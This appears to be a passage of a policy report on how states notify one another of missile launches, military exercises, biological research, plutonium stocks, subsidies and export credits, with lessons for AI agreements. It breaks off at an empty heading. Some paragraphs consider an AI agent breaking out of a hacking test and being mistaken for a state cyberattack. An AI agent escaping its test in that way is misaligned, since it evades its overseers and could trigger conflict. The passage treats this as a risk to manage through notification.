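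China again gave notice before it launched a missile from a submarine on 6 July 2026, but New Zealand said the warning came only two hours before the launch (Hürriyet Daily News, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*, 2026). The US State Department complained that its notice came just hours ahead and lacked key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). China's defence ministry presented the same notice as proof of openness.

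In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range missile and space launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Mission Norway, 2026) said that such notices do not restrict anyone's military development. China's disarmament ambassador objected that others were using his country's "goodwill" for geopolitical ends, according to *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026). A government that treats notice as a favour can choose the recipients, timing and details each time, and nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise.

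Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons why China is reluctant to give notice of its missile launches. American intelligence would learn when to watch, and the notices would draw attention to how many missiles China tests. Chinese officials may also fear that the United States would take more risks near China if it felt safer from escalation.

China made a binding agreement with Russia in 2009 to notify each other of launches. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that fly broadly towards the other country, along with space launches. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice and confirms the launch within 48 hours of it taking place. Each could skip the advance notice for one launch in the first five years and can now skip it for two a year. This allowance lets a government keep an especially sensitive test quiet without breaking or leaving the agreement. They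 have extended the agreement until December 2030.

The presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries. The presidents announced no agreement on notifying each other of missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a three-way agreement one of the more feasible next steps and suggests that China set up its own risk reduction centre.

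The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but its rules require 48 hours' notice of a call except in an emergency. Many attempts to use it have failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over direct contacts with the United States. A centre would address this problem, which could also affect the new AI channel. That channel would be more dependable if the staff at each end had standing permission to send a fixed set of messages and exchanged a test message every day.

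### The Vienna Document: exercises and questions about them

Armies gathered for an exercise are also well placed to attack, which can alarm other states. The Vienna Document, a politically binding text of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), is meant to reduce that fear. The OSCE has 57 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Under the 2011 version, members must announce a military activity at least 42 days ahead if it reaches any of several size thresholds, and invite foreign observers to the larger ones.

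| Forces taking part | Advance notice from | Observers from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Large artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

Members can also ask about activities that nobody has announced. A state that sees another's troops making unusual and significant movements outside their normal peacetime locations may send that state a query, which it should answer within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can call a meeting with the other and invite further members. It needs only a security concern to ask, not proof that the troops have crossed a threshold, much as the WHO can question a government because of a newspaper report.

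### Ukraine's question in February 2022

By early February 2022 Russia had assembled well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine. On 11 February Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia what its troops were doing along the border and in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced on 13 February that Russia had not answered. Ukraine called a meeting for 15 February, which Russia did not attend. OSCE members met again on 18 February, when the American ambassador estimated the force in and near Ukraine at between 169,000 and 190,000. Russia invaded on 24 February.

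The missing answer did not prove that an invasion was coming. Russia had also stayed away from a meeting that Ukraine called under the same rules in April 2021, and it did not invade that spring. Other evidence distinguished 2022, above all satellite images and American intelligence about Russian plans.

Russia's refusal to answer formally was still evidence against its public claim that its troops were on exercises and would go home. If the claim had been true, officials could easily have given the units, the purpose and the date of return, and other governments could have checked whether the troops left on time. The refusal was also on record before every OSCE member, including governments that doubted the American warnings.

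A query therefore works best alongside independent detection. Ukraine could ask a precise question because others could see the troops. If a state without evidence asked a rival about a secret AI project, a refusal would reveal much less, because governments with nothing to hide also refuse to discuss their laboratories.

### Exercises just under the line

Russia and Belarus said their Zapad exercise in September 2017 would involve 12,700 troops, 300 short of the level at which the Vienna Document requires states to invite observers. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000. The gap partly reflects what each side counted. Under the Vienna Document, states add troops together if they take part in the same activity under a single operational command. A government can therefore run several exercises at once under separate commanders and describe each as independent, even if the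 forces are rehearsing parts of the same war.

A government can also hold a snap exercise, which its own troops aren't told about in advance. Because of this, it can notify other states when the exercise starts instead of 42 days ahead. It doesn't have to invite observers unless the exercise lasts longer than 72 hours. The exception lets armies test their readiness, but governments can also use it to hide preparations. On 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise involving about 150,000 troops, and the next day armed men without insignia seized the parliament in Crimea.

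The label "exercise" served the same purpose in Belarus in 2022. Russia's deputy defence minister said that a joint exercise there would stay within the Vienna limits, while NATO expected 30,000 Russian combat troops. On the announced end date, Belarus said the forces would stay, and four days later some of them advanced on Kyiv.

A compute threshold in an AI agreement would create the same temptation, since a developer could split one large run into several projects with different names. The rule would have to count all the computation that contributes to the same model, whoever manages it. States would also need a right to ask about activity below the threshold, because no definition will cover every way of splitting the work.

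### What survived the collapse in relations

Russia stopped providing databases and admitting inspectors under New START, and by 2023 it had also stopped taking part in the Vienna Document's yearly exchange of military data. But Russia and the United States kept notifying each other of missile launches through the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START. The notices cover only one kind of event and take little effort, since each is a short message. The duty applies equally to both countries, because both test missiles and would suffer from a false alarm. Permanent offices send the notices routinely, so a minister doesn't have to make a political decision to cooperate each time.

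An agreement's subject may matter as much as its design, since few failures would be as bad as a mistaken nuclear war. But India and Pakistan's experience offers some support for small, regular exchanges. They have swapped lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several armed crises. Since 2005 they have also promised each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, although each complains that the other has failed to give notice of some tests.

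An accident involving the same two countries shows the limits of advance notice. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. Their launch agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give 72 hours' notice of an accident. India had hotlines to Pakistan but did not use them, and acknowledged the launch only about two days later. Pakistan could easily have mistaken the missile for an attack. An AI incident is much more like this accident than like a planned test, so an incident channel needs a duty to report immediately afterwards.

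Notices between rivals may also be of no help to anyone else. Russia warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The warning reduced the danger that Washington would misread the launch, but Russia did not warn Ukraine.

### Does a training run resemble a launch?

Governments might misread several kinds of AI activity, but they would not misread all of them at the same speed.

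| Event | What outsiders may see | What they could wrongly conclude | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test | Heat from the engine within minutes | A nuclear attack has begun | Minutes |
| Large exercise | Troops and vehicles gathering over weeks | An invasion is coming | Days or weeks |
| Frontier training run | New data centres, chip purchases and power use | A rival is about to gain a decisive lead | Weeks or months |
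| AI agent breaking out of a test | Intrusions into computer networks | The other government has ordered a cyberattack | Hours or days |

A missile launch is a poor analogy for a training run. A training run may last three months, and it harms nobody abroad simply by taking place. If an intelligence agency misjudges its purpose, ministers have time to ask questions and look for more evidence. The developer's government also has less reason to volunteer notice than a government testing a missile, which could bring a nuclear attack on itself by staying silent. Not announcing a training run mostly keeps a commercial or military secret.

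A training run is more like a military exercise than a missile launch. Outsiders may see the build-up to either a training run or an exercise without knowing whether its purpose is harmless or threatening. A right to ask questions would therefore suit training runs better than a 24-hour warning. If one government noticed a very large new data centre in another country drawing full power, it could ask whether the site was training a model or serving customers, and the other government would have to reply within a set time. The answer might be false, but it would commit that government to a claim others could later check.

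A test of an agent's hacking abilities is the AI activity most like a missile launch, because another government could mistake an escaped agent for a deliberate attack and have only hours to respond. If the US government had given China the test dates, the agents' network addresses and a telephone number in advance, Chinese officials would have reason to call before retaliating. The notice would protect the United States as well as China, and rivals have kept sending missile launch notices for the same reason.

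Notice of a test would reveal much less than a description of the model. Governments would need to give notice only of tests with some route to the internet and enough agents to cause wide disruption; otherwise the centres would receive hundreds of messages a week. The government could confirm afterwards that the test had ended and that no agent had left it, as Russia and China confirm their launches.

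The main danger is that a government could use an announced test as cover for a real attack, as Russia did with an announced exercise in Belarus. The notice should therefore give the recipient no reason to tolerate an intrusion. The recipient's staff could still block the listed addresses at once, and the sender would have to stop the agents on request. An attacker could also imitate an announced test, so the two centres would need to confirm by secure message whether a particular intrusion was part of the test.

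## Annual declarations on biological research, plutonium and subsidies

Officials know when notice of a missile test is due because the test has a date. Under other agreements, governments are meant to report on themselves every year whether or not anything has happened, and such reports are easy to put off. Governments often fail to send the forms on biological research, figures on civil plutonium and lists of subsidies they have promised each other. Yet members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which receives the subsidy lists, send it thousands of notices a year about draft product rules.

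### The biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon, so in 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year to reduce suspicion. They file by 15 April for the previous calendar year, on forms that cover:

- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and national biodefence programmes (form A);
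- unusual outbreaks of disease (form B);
- policy on publishing biological research (form C);
- laws and regulations (form E);
- past offensive and defensive weapons research, back to 1946 (form F);
- factories that make vaccines for people (form G).

The parties dropped form D, on scientific contacts, in 2011. A state with nothing new to declare can tick boxes on a cover sheet. A state with a biodefence programme has much more to do, because it must give the location, laboratory space, staff numbers and funding of its main sites, and those details may be spread across several ministries.

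The duty to file annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention comes from decisions of the parties' review conferences, not from the convention's text, and governments generally treat it as politically binding. A state that doesn't file faces no penalty. In a typical year, a few dozen states filed in the 1990s, fewer than half of the parties in the 2010s, and about half of the nearly 190 parties in the early 2020s.

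The public can read a state's forms only if that state agrees, as UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) explains, and only a minority of filing states agree. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, see the forms as a promising tool limited by low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, restricted access and too little analysis. The convention's small support unit collects and circulates the forms but has no mandate to judge whether they are true.

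The Soviet case shows how little a state risks by filing a false form. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. A defector told Britain about it in 1989, and Russia acknowledged it on form F in 1992, though incompletely. The forms had not exposed the programme, but form F gave the new government an official place to admit to it.

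At a UN briefing in August 2025, the support unit said the forms had not changed since 2011, although the parties had repeatedly discussed how to get more and better declarations. An electronic system introduced in 2018 made filing easier. In 2022 the parties also set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its transparency measures. By October 2025 the group had a draft final report to discuss (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025), and its ninth session was due in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

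### China's missing plutonium figures

Nine states agreed guidelines in 1997 for managing plutonium from civil nuclear programmes: Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA publishes the guidelines as INFCIRC/549, but they are not a treaty and do not provide for inspections.

Each state declares how much separated plutonium it held at the end of the year. Separated plutonium has been extracted from used fuel, and a government could use it in weapons much sooner than plutonium still inside the fuel. The state breaks down the total by location, such as storage, fuel factories or reactors. It also reports how much belongs to foreign owners and how much of its own is abroad, and it estimates how much plutonium is still in used fuel.

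China's first declared stock of separated civil plutonium was 13.8 kilograms at the end of 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. By the end of 2016 the stock had grown to 40.9 kilograms, about five times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows that China's reports for 2017 to 2024 were all missing on 2 March 2026, and the panel's June update on world stocks still gives the 2016 figure as China's last.

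China stopped its annual plutonium reports while it was developing reactors and reprocessing plants that could give it far more plutonium. In *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, former US State Department officials Ford and Countryman call this industrial-scale production destabilising and worry about how far China means to expand its nuclear arsenal. China may have stopped reporting to hide a military purpose, or because it saw no benefit in giving rivals a yearly figure, and the missing reports alone cannot show which.

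The United States also missed its report for 2023. Its next report gave some of the missing data, including a total of 49 tonnes of plutonium, so this gap looks more like an administrative failure than concealment.

Outsiders noticed both gaps because they use the figures. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) temporarily used the American numbers for 2022 to calculate world totals. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that publishes yearly estimates of nuclear stocks, found no British declaration to the IAEA, so it took a figure from the British regulator's website.

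Some entries can also be checked against another state's declaration. France declared that it held 14,079 kilograms of Japanese plutonium at the end of 2024, and Japan declares how much it keeps abroad. If the figures didn't match, both governments would have to explain the difference. No other state declares a matching figure for plutonium that China makes and stores at home.

### Subsidies: a legal duty that most members miss

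WTO members have a legal duty to report the subsidies they give to particular companies or industries. They file full reports every two years. A report should describe each programme's purpose, duration and cost, and include statistics that let others judge its effect on trade. A member that thinks it has nothing to report sends a "nil" notification.

By 30 October 2026, 73 WTO members had filed the subsidy reports due on 30 June 2025 and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). That is a filing rate of 44 per cent, including nil reports, against 77 per cent for 1995, though the comparison is a little unfair because members have had three decades to send late reports for 1995. The rate was about as poor at the same stage of the 2015 round, when 89 members had not filed 16 months after the deadline, according to Williams's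 *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies* (2016).

An honest subsidy report can hurt the country that sends it. If subsidised goods harm an industry in an importing country, that country may impose a countervailing duty, an extra tariff meant to cancel out the subsidy. Under WTO rules, reporting a subsidy is not an admission that it is illegal, but a competitor's lawyers can still use the facts in the report.

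Bown and Hillman (2019) note that WTO members also disagree about what a subsidy is. A government may report only what it regards as one, and it can justify leaving out cheap loans from a state bank by calling them ordinary business. They found that some governments are afraid to challenge Chinese subsidies because China might retaliate outside the WTO.

Lack of staff explains some of the gaps. Officials have to ask many ministries, and sometimes regional governments, about their programmes, even to confirm that there are none. The WTO offers to help poorer members identify programmes and draft their reports, yet only nine of the 33 members invited to a session in November 2026 had said they would come. The committee's chair is also planning a webinar on using AI tools to prepare the reports. These tools could save time on drafting, but they won't change whether a government wants to file.

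Subsidies are also only one of many subjects on which WTO members must report. In November 2026 members asked the WTO's staff for a yearly analysis of reporting on trade in goods, covering 92 requirements, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). A small trade ministry with a list that long will probably start with the reports that someone is waiting for.

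### When one member reports another's subsidies

A member that believes another has left out a subsidy can ask it to report the programme. If the other member still doesn't, the first can report the programme to the subsidies committee in a counter-notification.

The United States used the procedure against China and India in October 2011. It listed nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones, according to AFP's *US seeks WTO action on China, India subsidies* (2011). China had filed only one report since joining the WTO in 2001, and it covered the years up to 2004. India had just filed its first report in almost ten years, which listed three programmes. USTR, the US trade negotiator's office, compiled the US lists with the Commerce Department. The lists drew partly on an American investigation into China's support for green technology, and few other governments could afford that much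 research.

China filed its second report, covering 2005 to 2008, later the same month. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, although officials must have begun such a long document earlier. The United States kept pressing China about the nearly 200 subsidies on its 2011 list and submitted a second list, of more than 100, in 2014, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Subsidies Enforcement*. It submitted a third list in 2015 and a fourth, on fisheries, in 2016, which brought the total to over 400 Chinese measures (US Department of Commerce, 2017).

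Counter-notification puts the missing programmes on the record without making the subsidising government confirm them. It works only if another government can find the programmes independently, which was possible here because many Chinese subsidies appear in published laws and budgets.

### Draft technical regulations

WTO members must also announce many product rules, such as a new label for batteries or a safety test for toys, before adopting them. They must do this when a rule could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. They must send the notice while they can still change the draft, and must consider other members' comments. The responsible committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments.

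Members sent more than 4,000 such notices in 2024. Exporters can sign up for alerts about their products, and if a draft would shut out their goods, they can ask their government to object. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, found that trading partners address most of the concerns governments raise for their firms, and that only a handful become formal disputes. The WTO counted 201 concerns about technical regulations between mid-October 2024 and mid-October 2025, or roughly one for every 20 notices sent in 2024.

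In November 2026 the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade Committee discussed 79 concerns and adopted guidelines for sharing information that members have no duty to report, according to *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

The success rate is lower for concerns that reach the WTO's Goods Council, which covers all trade in goods. By October 2026, members had reported 85 of its 241 concerns as fully or partly resolved. These may be harder cases, but the true figure could be higher because members often don't say what happened to a concern.

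Thousands of notices do not prove that members comply well, because nobody knows how many drafts they should have announced. The subsidies committee, by contrast, can count exactly which members have failed to file. Some members also send hundreds of notices a year and others almost none.

### Why one record is fuller than the others

| Report | Risk to an honest sender | Who reads it | What follows a gap | Record |
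|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological forms | Suspicion about defence research | Few analysts, and many forms are restricted | Nothing | About half of parties in the early 2020s |
| Civil plutonium | Reveals a stock that could be used in weapons | Researchers who publish yearly totals | Public criticism | No Chinese figure since 2016 |
| Subsidies | Evidence for extra tariffs | Competing governments and WTO staff | Reminders, rarely a counter-notification | 73 of 166 members for 2025 |
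| Draft regulations | Objections to the draft | Exporters and their governments | Complaints, occasionally a formal dispute | More than 4,000 notices in 2024 |

The same WTO members give notice of draft rules far more readily than they report their subsidies. Workload can explain only part of this difference. A notice about one draft is shorter than a survey of all subsidies, but Uganda, a poor country with a small administration, has been among the most frequent senders of these notices. China's plutonium declaration required only a few figures that its officials already had to keep.

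Exposure probably matters more. A subsidy report gives competitors evidence about money the government has already spent. When a government gives notice of a draft rule, it can still answer objections by changing the wording, which is easier than a dispute after factories have adapted to the rule.

A government also gains little by keeping a product rule secret. It has to publish the rule eventually for companies to follow it, and foreign exporters will find out when customs officers stop their goods, which gives them a reason to complain. Indonesia, which exports clove cigarettes, challenged a US ban on flavoured cigarettes, and in 2011 a WTO panel found that the United States had broken the notification rules when it introduced the ban. Subsidies are easier to hide, because a foreign company that loses a sale to a subsidised competitor may never learn why.

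These explanations overlap, and four systems are too few to tell them apart reliably. But they suggest that adding staff or simplifying forms will help mainly where governments are already willing to report.

### What an incomplete record is good for

Defenders of these systems can argue that even poor reports are useful. To fill in a form, a government has to find out what its ministries and laboratories are doing, and it usually names an official whom other governments can call. Old reports also provide a baseline. Without China's plutonium figures for 2010 to 2016, nobody could say what changed afterwards. American officials would also have had a harder time showing what was missing from China's subsidy reporting if it had not filed its thin report in 2006.

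This defence is weaker when many honest states also fail to report, because a missing report then reveals little. Suppose 5 per cent of states are hiding something and none of them files. If half of the honest states also fail to file, only about 10 per cent of missing reports come from states with something to hide. If 95 per cent of honest states file, that share rises to about 51 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, since real concealers may file false reports, as the Soviet Union did. But they show why China's silence stands out among nine states, while a missing biological form attracts little attention.

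### An annual declaration of AI computing capacity

Governments could declare each year how many advanced AI chips are on their territory, much as they declare plutonium. Scher and colleagues included the location and capacity of data centres in the yearly exchange they proposed for the United States and China. Inspectors could later check the declared number of chips, though it would give no warning of a particular training run.

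A small group of states should file declarations first, because the United States and China have most of the leading AI supercomputers' capacity. If every UN member were asked to file, most would have nothing to report, and missing declarations from other states would make it easier to overlook one missing from China or the United States.

The states would need a firmer definition of which chips to count than WTO members have of a subsidy. They could list chip types or set a minimum performance, and count every chip that qualifies, whether it is used to train a model, used to serve customers or still in a warehouse. If they counted only chips "used for frontier AI", each government could decide for itself what to leave out.

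Where possible, countries should also declare things that can be checked against another country's entries. An exporting country could declare the chips it shipped to each destination, the destination could declare the chips it received, and both could report computing capacity that foreign companies own. An unexplained difference would give either country reason to query the other.

This is also where a declaration would expose its sender most. Chinese companies may hold American chips obtained despite US export controls. If China truthfully listed its chips by model, that would help American officials find the smugglers, so Beijing would have good reason to leave those chips out or refuse to file. The states could declare only total computing power, without naming chip models or suppliers. China might find that easier to accept, but the totals would be much harder to compare with shipping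 records. A US promise not to use the declarations in export-control cases would protect China better, but Washington would find it hard to make.

Annual declarations may also be too infrequent for AI. France's own stock of civil plutonium grew by about 3 per cent in 2024, so an old figure is still a fair guide. But if a country's AI computing capacity doubled every year, a 14-month-old figure would be less than half the true amount. A short form every six months, with totals rounded to protect details of individual sites, would be more useful than a long annual one.

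Somebody also has to read the declarations. A small office could compare the figures with power use and known chip sales, and publish each state's filing date even if the figures stayed confidential. Any participant could also submit its own estimate of another's capacity, as the United States did with Chinese subsidies. For large data centres, it could often do this without revealing intelligence sources.

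## Export credits and sensitive exports: telling competitors the terms of a deal

Subsidy reports to the WTO mostly describe money already spent. For one kind of subsidy, cheap loans to foreign buyers, a smaller group of governments has agreed to share the terms of some deals before signing them. A competitor can then offer the same terms, so the government that wanted to undercut it gains nothing. Suppliers of AI chips and models could use parts of this procedure, but matching a competitor's weaker safeguard does more harm than matching its cheap loan.

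### Why governments fear being undercut

A foreign buyer of trains or turbines often wants years to pay. An export credit is a loan, guarantee or insurance policy that lets the buyer defer payment (OECD definition, quoted in Sanchez, 2008, *The WTO and the OECD Rules on Export Credits*). Governments provide this support through export credit agencies, which can be public bodies or private companies acting for the state (OECD, *Export credits*). By 2017 about 60 public agencies were providing more than $200 billion in medium- and long-term finance.

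Suppose a railway in Kenya is choosing between Japanese and South Korean trains of similar price and quality. If South Korea's export credit agency offers a cheaper loan, Japan's may have to match it or lose the order. The railway also has an incentive to tell each side that the other has offered a better loan. If Japanese officials can't check the claim, they may cut their rate to beat an offer that nobody made. Similarly, when AI access terms are secret, a country can end up weakening its safeguards to compete with an offer that doesn't exist.

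### The limits on what a government may offer

The current text of the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) took effect on 22 January 2026. Its participants are Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers official support with a repayment term of two years or more, but not for military equipment or farm commodities. Its stated purpose is to make exporters compete on quality and price rather than on how generous their governments' support is.

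A government that finances a fixed-rate loan must charge at least the minimum interest rate set for the loan's currency. That minimum is the yield on government bonds of a suitable length plus a margin, currently one percentage point. New rates take effect on the 15th of each month, so the minimum follows the market without negotiation, unlike a compute threshold written into a treaty. The government must also charge a fee for the risk that the buyer will not repay.

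The buyer must pay at least 15 per cent of the contract up front and may take up to 15 years to repay the rest, or 12 for most conventional power plants, but never longer than the useful life of the goods or the project. The OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* allows up to 22 years for some climate and nuclear projects.

### Which deals competitors hear about, and when

Governments can make most loans within these limits without advance notice and report them afterwards. They must give notice before committing to a deal that uses certain exceptions or runs unusually long. The size limit is 10 million special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund, or very roughly $14 million.

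| Situation | What the government must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan above the size limit and longer than ten years | Notify all participants before committing | At least 10 calendar days |
| Loan above the size limit with a risk fee based on a foreign guarantor, or lowered by certain techniques | Notify, then wait longer if anyone asks for a discussion | 10 days, plus 10 more |
| Most aid tied to the donor's exports | Notify before bidding closes or the government commits | At least 30 working days |
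| Another participant asks about a deal | Answer as fully as possible | 7 calendar days |
| Another participant suspects over-generous terms | Clarify the offer | 2 working days |

Officials exchange these messages in confidence through named contact points. A participant with reasonable grounds to suspect that an offer breaks the limits can also ask for a meeting within five working days of the other side clarifying its terms. The terms cannot take effect until the meeting reaches an outcome.

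The participants can also agree a "common line", a set of special terms for one deal or situation. The secretariat's register does not show who proposed a common line. Governments have 20 days to respond and then another eight. After that, silence counts as acceptance, so a busy ministry cannot block a proposal by failing to answer.

As a last resort, a participant may match a competitor's terms, even if the competitor is outside the group. It must first make every reasonable effort to verify that the competing offer has official support, and it must also tell the other participants what it plans to offer. The duty to verify protects governments against bluffs like the Kenyan railway's.

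### A hundred-million-dollar loan

Suppose South Korea lends the railway $100 million, to be repaid in ten equal annual instalments, at 4 per cent when the minimum is 5. In the first year the railway owes the full amount and saves $1 million in interest. In the second it owes $90 million and saves $900,000, and so on:

0.01 × (100 + 90 + 80 + … + 10) = 0.01 × 550 = $5.5 million

Most of the saving comes early, so discounting it at 5 per cent a year reduces it only to about $4.6 million. With a 15 per cent down payment, the contract is worth about $118 million, so the cheap loan amounts to a price cut of almost 4 per cent. That could easily decide a close competition.

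This loan runs for exactly ten years, so its length would not trigger advance notice. Japan would probably hear about the low rate from its own train maker. It could ask South Korea about the deal, or report its suspicion to the secretariat and have a clarification two working days later. If South Korea kept its offer, Japan could match it. The railway would then receive the same $5.5 million whichever trains it bought, and would choose on quality and price. Taxpayers in the winning country would pay that money even though it gave their exporter no advantage.

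A government has little reason to undercut a competitor if it expects the competitor to match its offer. The threat of matching works only if the competitor learns of the offer before the buyer signs and can afford to match it, which favours large countries with money to spend.

### How trade law backs a gentlemen's agreement

The OECD text describes the Arrangement as a "Gentlemen's Agreement". The Arrangement sets no penalties, and a participant can leave with 180 days' notice. But WTO members are bound by a treaty that prohibits export subsidies, and that treaty exempts export credits that follow the Arrangement's interest rate rules.

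The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* lists examples of export subsidies. One is a government loan at a lower rate than the government itself pays to borrow, if the loan secures a material advantage in credit terms. But a loan does not count as a prohibited export subsidy if it conforms to the interest rate provisions of an international undertaking on export credits that at least twelve original WTO members had joined by 1 January 1979. The Arrangement, which began in 1978, fits that description. A country outside the Arrangement gets the same protection if it applies those provisions in practice.

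A government that lends below the minimum rate loses this protection. A complaining country still has to show that the loan is a prohibited subsidy, but if the complaint succeeds and the government does not comply, the WTO can authorise trade countermeasures. The voluntary lending rules therefore get some legal force from a separate treaty.

Brazil and Canada tested this in a long fight over regional jets. *Flying Over Uncharted Territory* identifies their cases as the first WTO disputes to address the safe harbour. Brazil was paying part of the interest for foreign buyers of its aircraft. In 2000 a panel found that Brazil had not brought the scheme into line with WTO rules, and rejected Brazil's argument that the treaty's export credit paragraph allowed the payments. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement DS046*, the panel added that a country facing an offer it could not lawfully match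 should challenge the offer at the WTO. Brazil then revised the scheme and argued, in a submission to the WTO, that the new payments met the Arrangement's interest requirements.

Canada lost a later case about its own loans. Research Money's *WTO rules against Canada in aircraft dispute* reports that WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to impose countermeasures worth $385 million, apparently in Canadian dollars. Canada had defended one loan as matching a Brazilian offer, but the panel did not accept that matching an offer outside the limits brought the loan within the safe harbour. The current Arrangement treats properly matched terms as conforming to its own rules, but it is uncertain whether a future WTO panel would agree.

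After these disputes, the participants rewrote the text in 2003 to make it clearer and easier for outsiders to apply, according to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). In 2007 Brazil joined the separate rules on aircraft, which included a procedure for exchanging information and settling disputes early. Brazil had an incentive to join because it could then ask about its competitors' loans and help write the rules for its own.

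Brazil had complained about that imbalance in a submission to the WTO. It objected that panels applied later versions of the Arrangement, not just the one that existed when countries negotiated the subsidy treaty. A group of OECD members could therefore change the terms of an exception that mattered to every exporter.

### Success in the 1980s, and lending outside the rules

In *Disciplining trade finance*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik (1989) studied the regime after its first decade and judged it a success. He explained this by the structure of government institutions, the relative power of states and the practical value of information. In the example of the trains, information is valuable because both governments would want to know whether the buyer was bluffing. Institutions could matter because a finance ministry that has to fund cheap loans has more reason to limit them than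 a trade ministry does.

US power also helped. Some governments got round the limits by mixing aid with export loans, so in 1986 the US Congress created a "war chest", a fund to match such offers. The participants tightened the rules on aid the following year. The timing suggests that the threat had an effect, though other governments also wanted to save money.

When Moravcsik wrote, the participants did most of the world's official export lending. China has since become one of the largest lenders and has not joined the Arrangement. The US government estimates that the share of official export finance that followed the Arrangement fell from nearly all in 1999 to about a third by the mid-2010s. The exact share is uncertain because China does not publish the terms of most of its loans. A participant may match a Chinese offer, but Chinese officials have no duty to disclose its terms when asked.

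The United States and China started wider negotiations in 2012 to write rules that would include China, India, Brazil and others. In November 2020 the United States, the European Union and several other participants suspended the technical talks for lack of progress.

The participants have since loosened their own limits. A reform in July 2023 raised the standard maximum repayment term to 15 years for all countries, from 8.5 years for rich OECD countries and ten for others. Atkins, in *Coming to an Arrangement*, links the reform to competition with China and India. Business at OECD, a lobby group, reported in June 2026 that it had presented its priorities for a second round of changes (*OECD export credits consultation*, 2026). A report to the Council of the EU (2026) says the system built on the Arrangement has faced increasing challenges. *Will OECD governments avoid the path towards a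 new credit war*, a paper on the website of EKF, the Danish export credit agency, warns of a race to the bottom on a scale not seen since the 1970s.

The decline shows how much the participants depended on having the main competitors in the group, not that exchanging information stopped working among them. When a large lender stays outside, the members have to choose between losing orders, paying to match terms they can hardly verify, and relaxing the limits for everyone.

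### Refused exports: "consult first" and "do not undercut"

Suppliers of dangerous goods have the opposite worry. When one government refuses to sell a machine that could help make nuclear weapons, the buyer may get it from another country that doesn't know about the refusal, so the first country loses the sale without stopping the buyer.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. They notify each other when they refuse an export of dual-use equipment, meaning goods with both civilian and nuclear weapons uses. Another member should not approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting the government that refused.

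The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia but not China, covers conventional arms and a broader range of dual-use technology. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, members report refusing a sale to a non-member country preferably within 30 days, and within 60 at the latest. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal must report the approval by the same deadlines, but does not have to ask beforehand.

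| Rule after country A refuses a sale | What country B must do | Can B still sell? |
|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement | Tell the other members that it has approved the sale | Yes |
| Consult first, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Discuss the case with A before deciding | Yes, even if A still objects |
| Do not undercut, in the strict sense | Refuse as long as A's refusal stands | No |

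Officials often call a duty to consult a "no-undercut" policy, but a duty to consult doesn't forbid undercutting. It gives A a chance to tell B what it knows about the buyer, and B still decides whether to sell. A strict ban on undercutting would close the gap more reliably, but it would also give A a veto over B's trade. A could refuse a customer during a quarrel over something else, and B's companies would lose the business. CoCom, the Western allies' export-control committee during the Cold War, let any member block another's sale of embargoed goods, but its members had a common opponent, and they closed it in 1994.

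Both of today's groups have politically binding rules and keep their notices confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often one supplier has turned a buyer away because another had already refused.

### Notices about AI customers and safeguards

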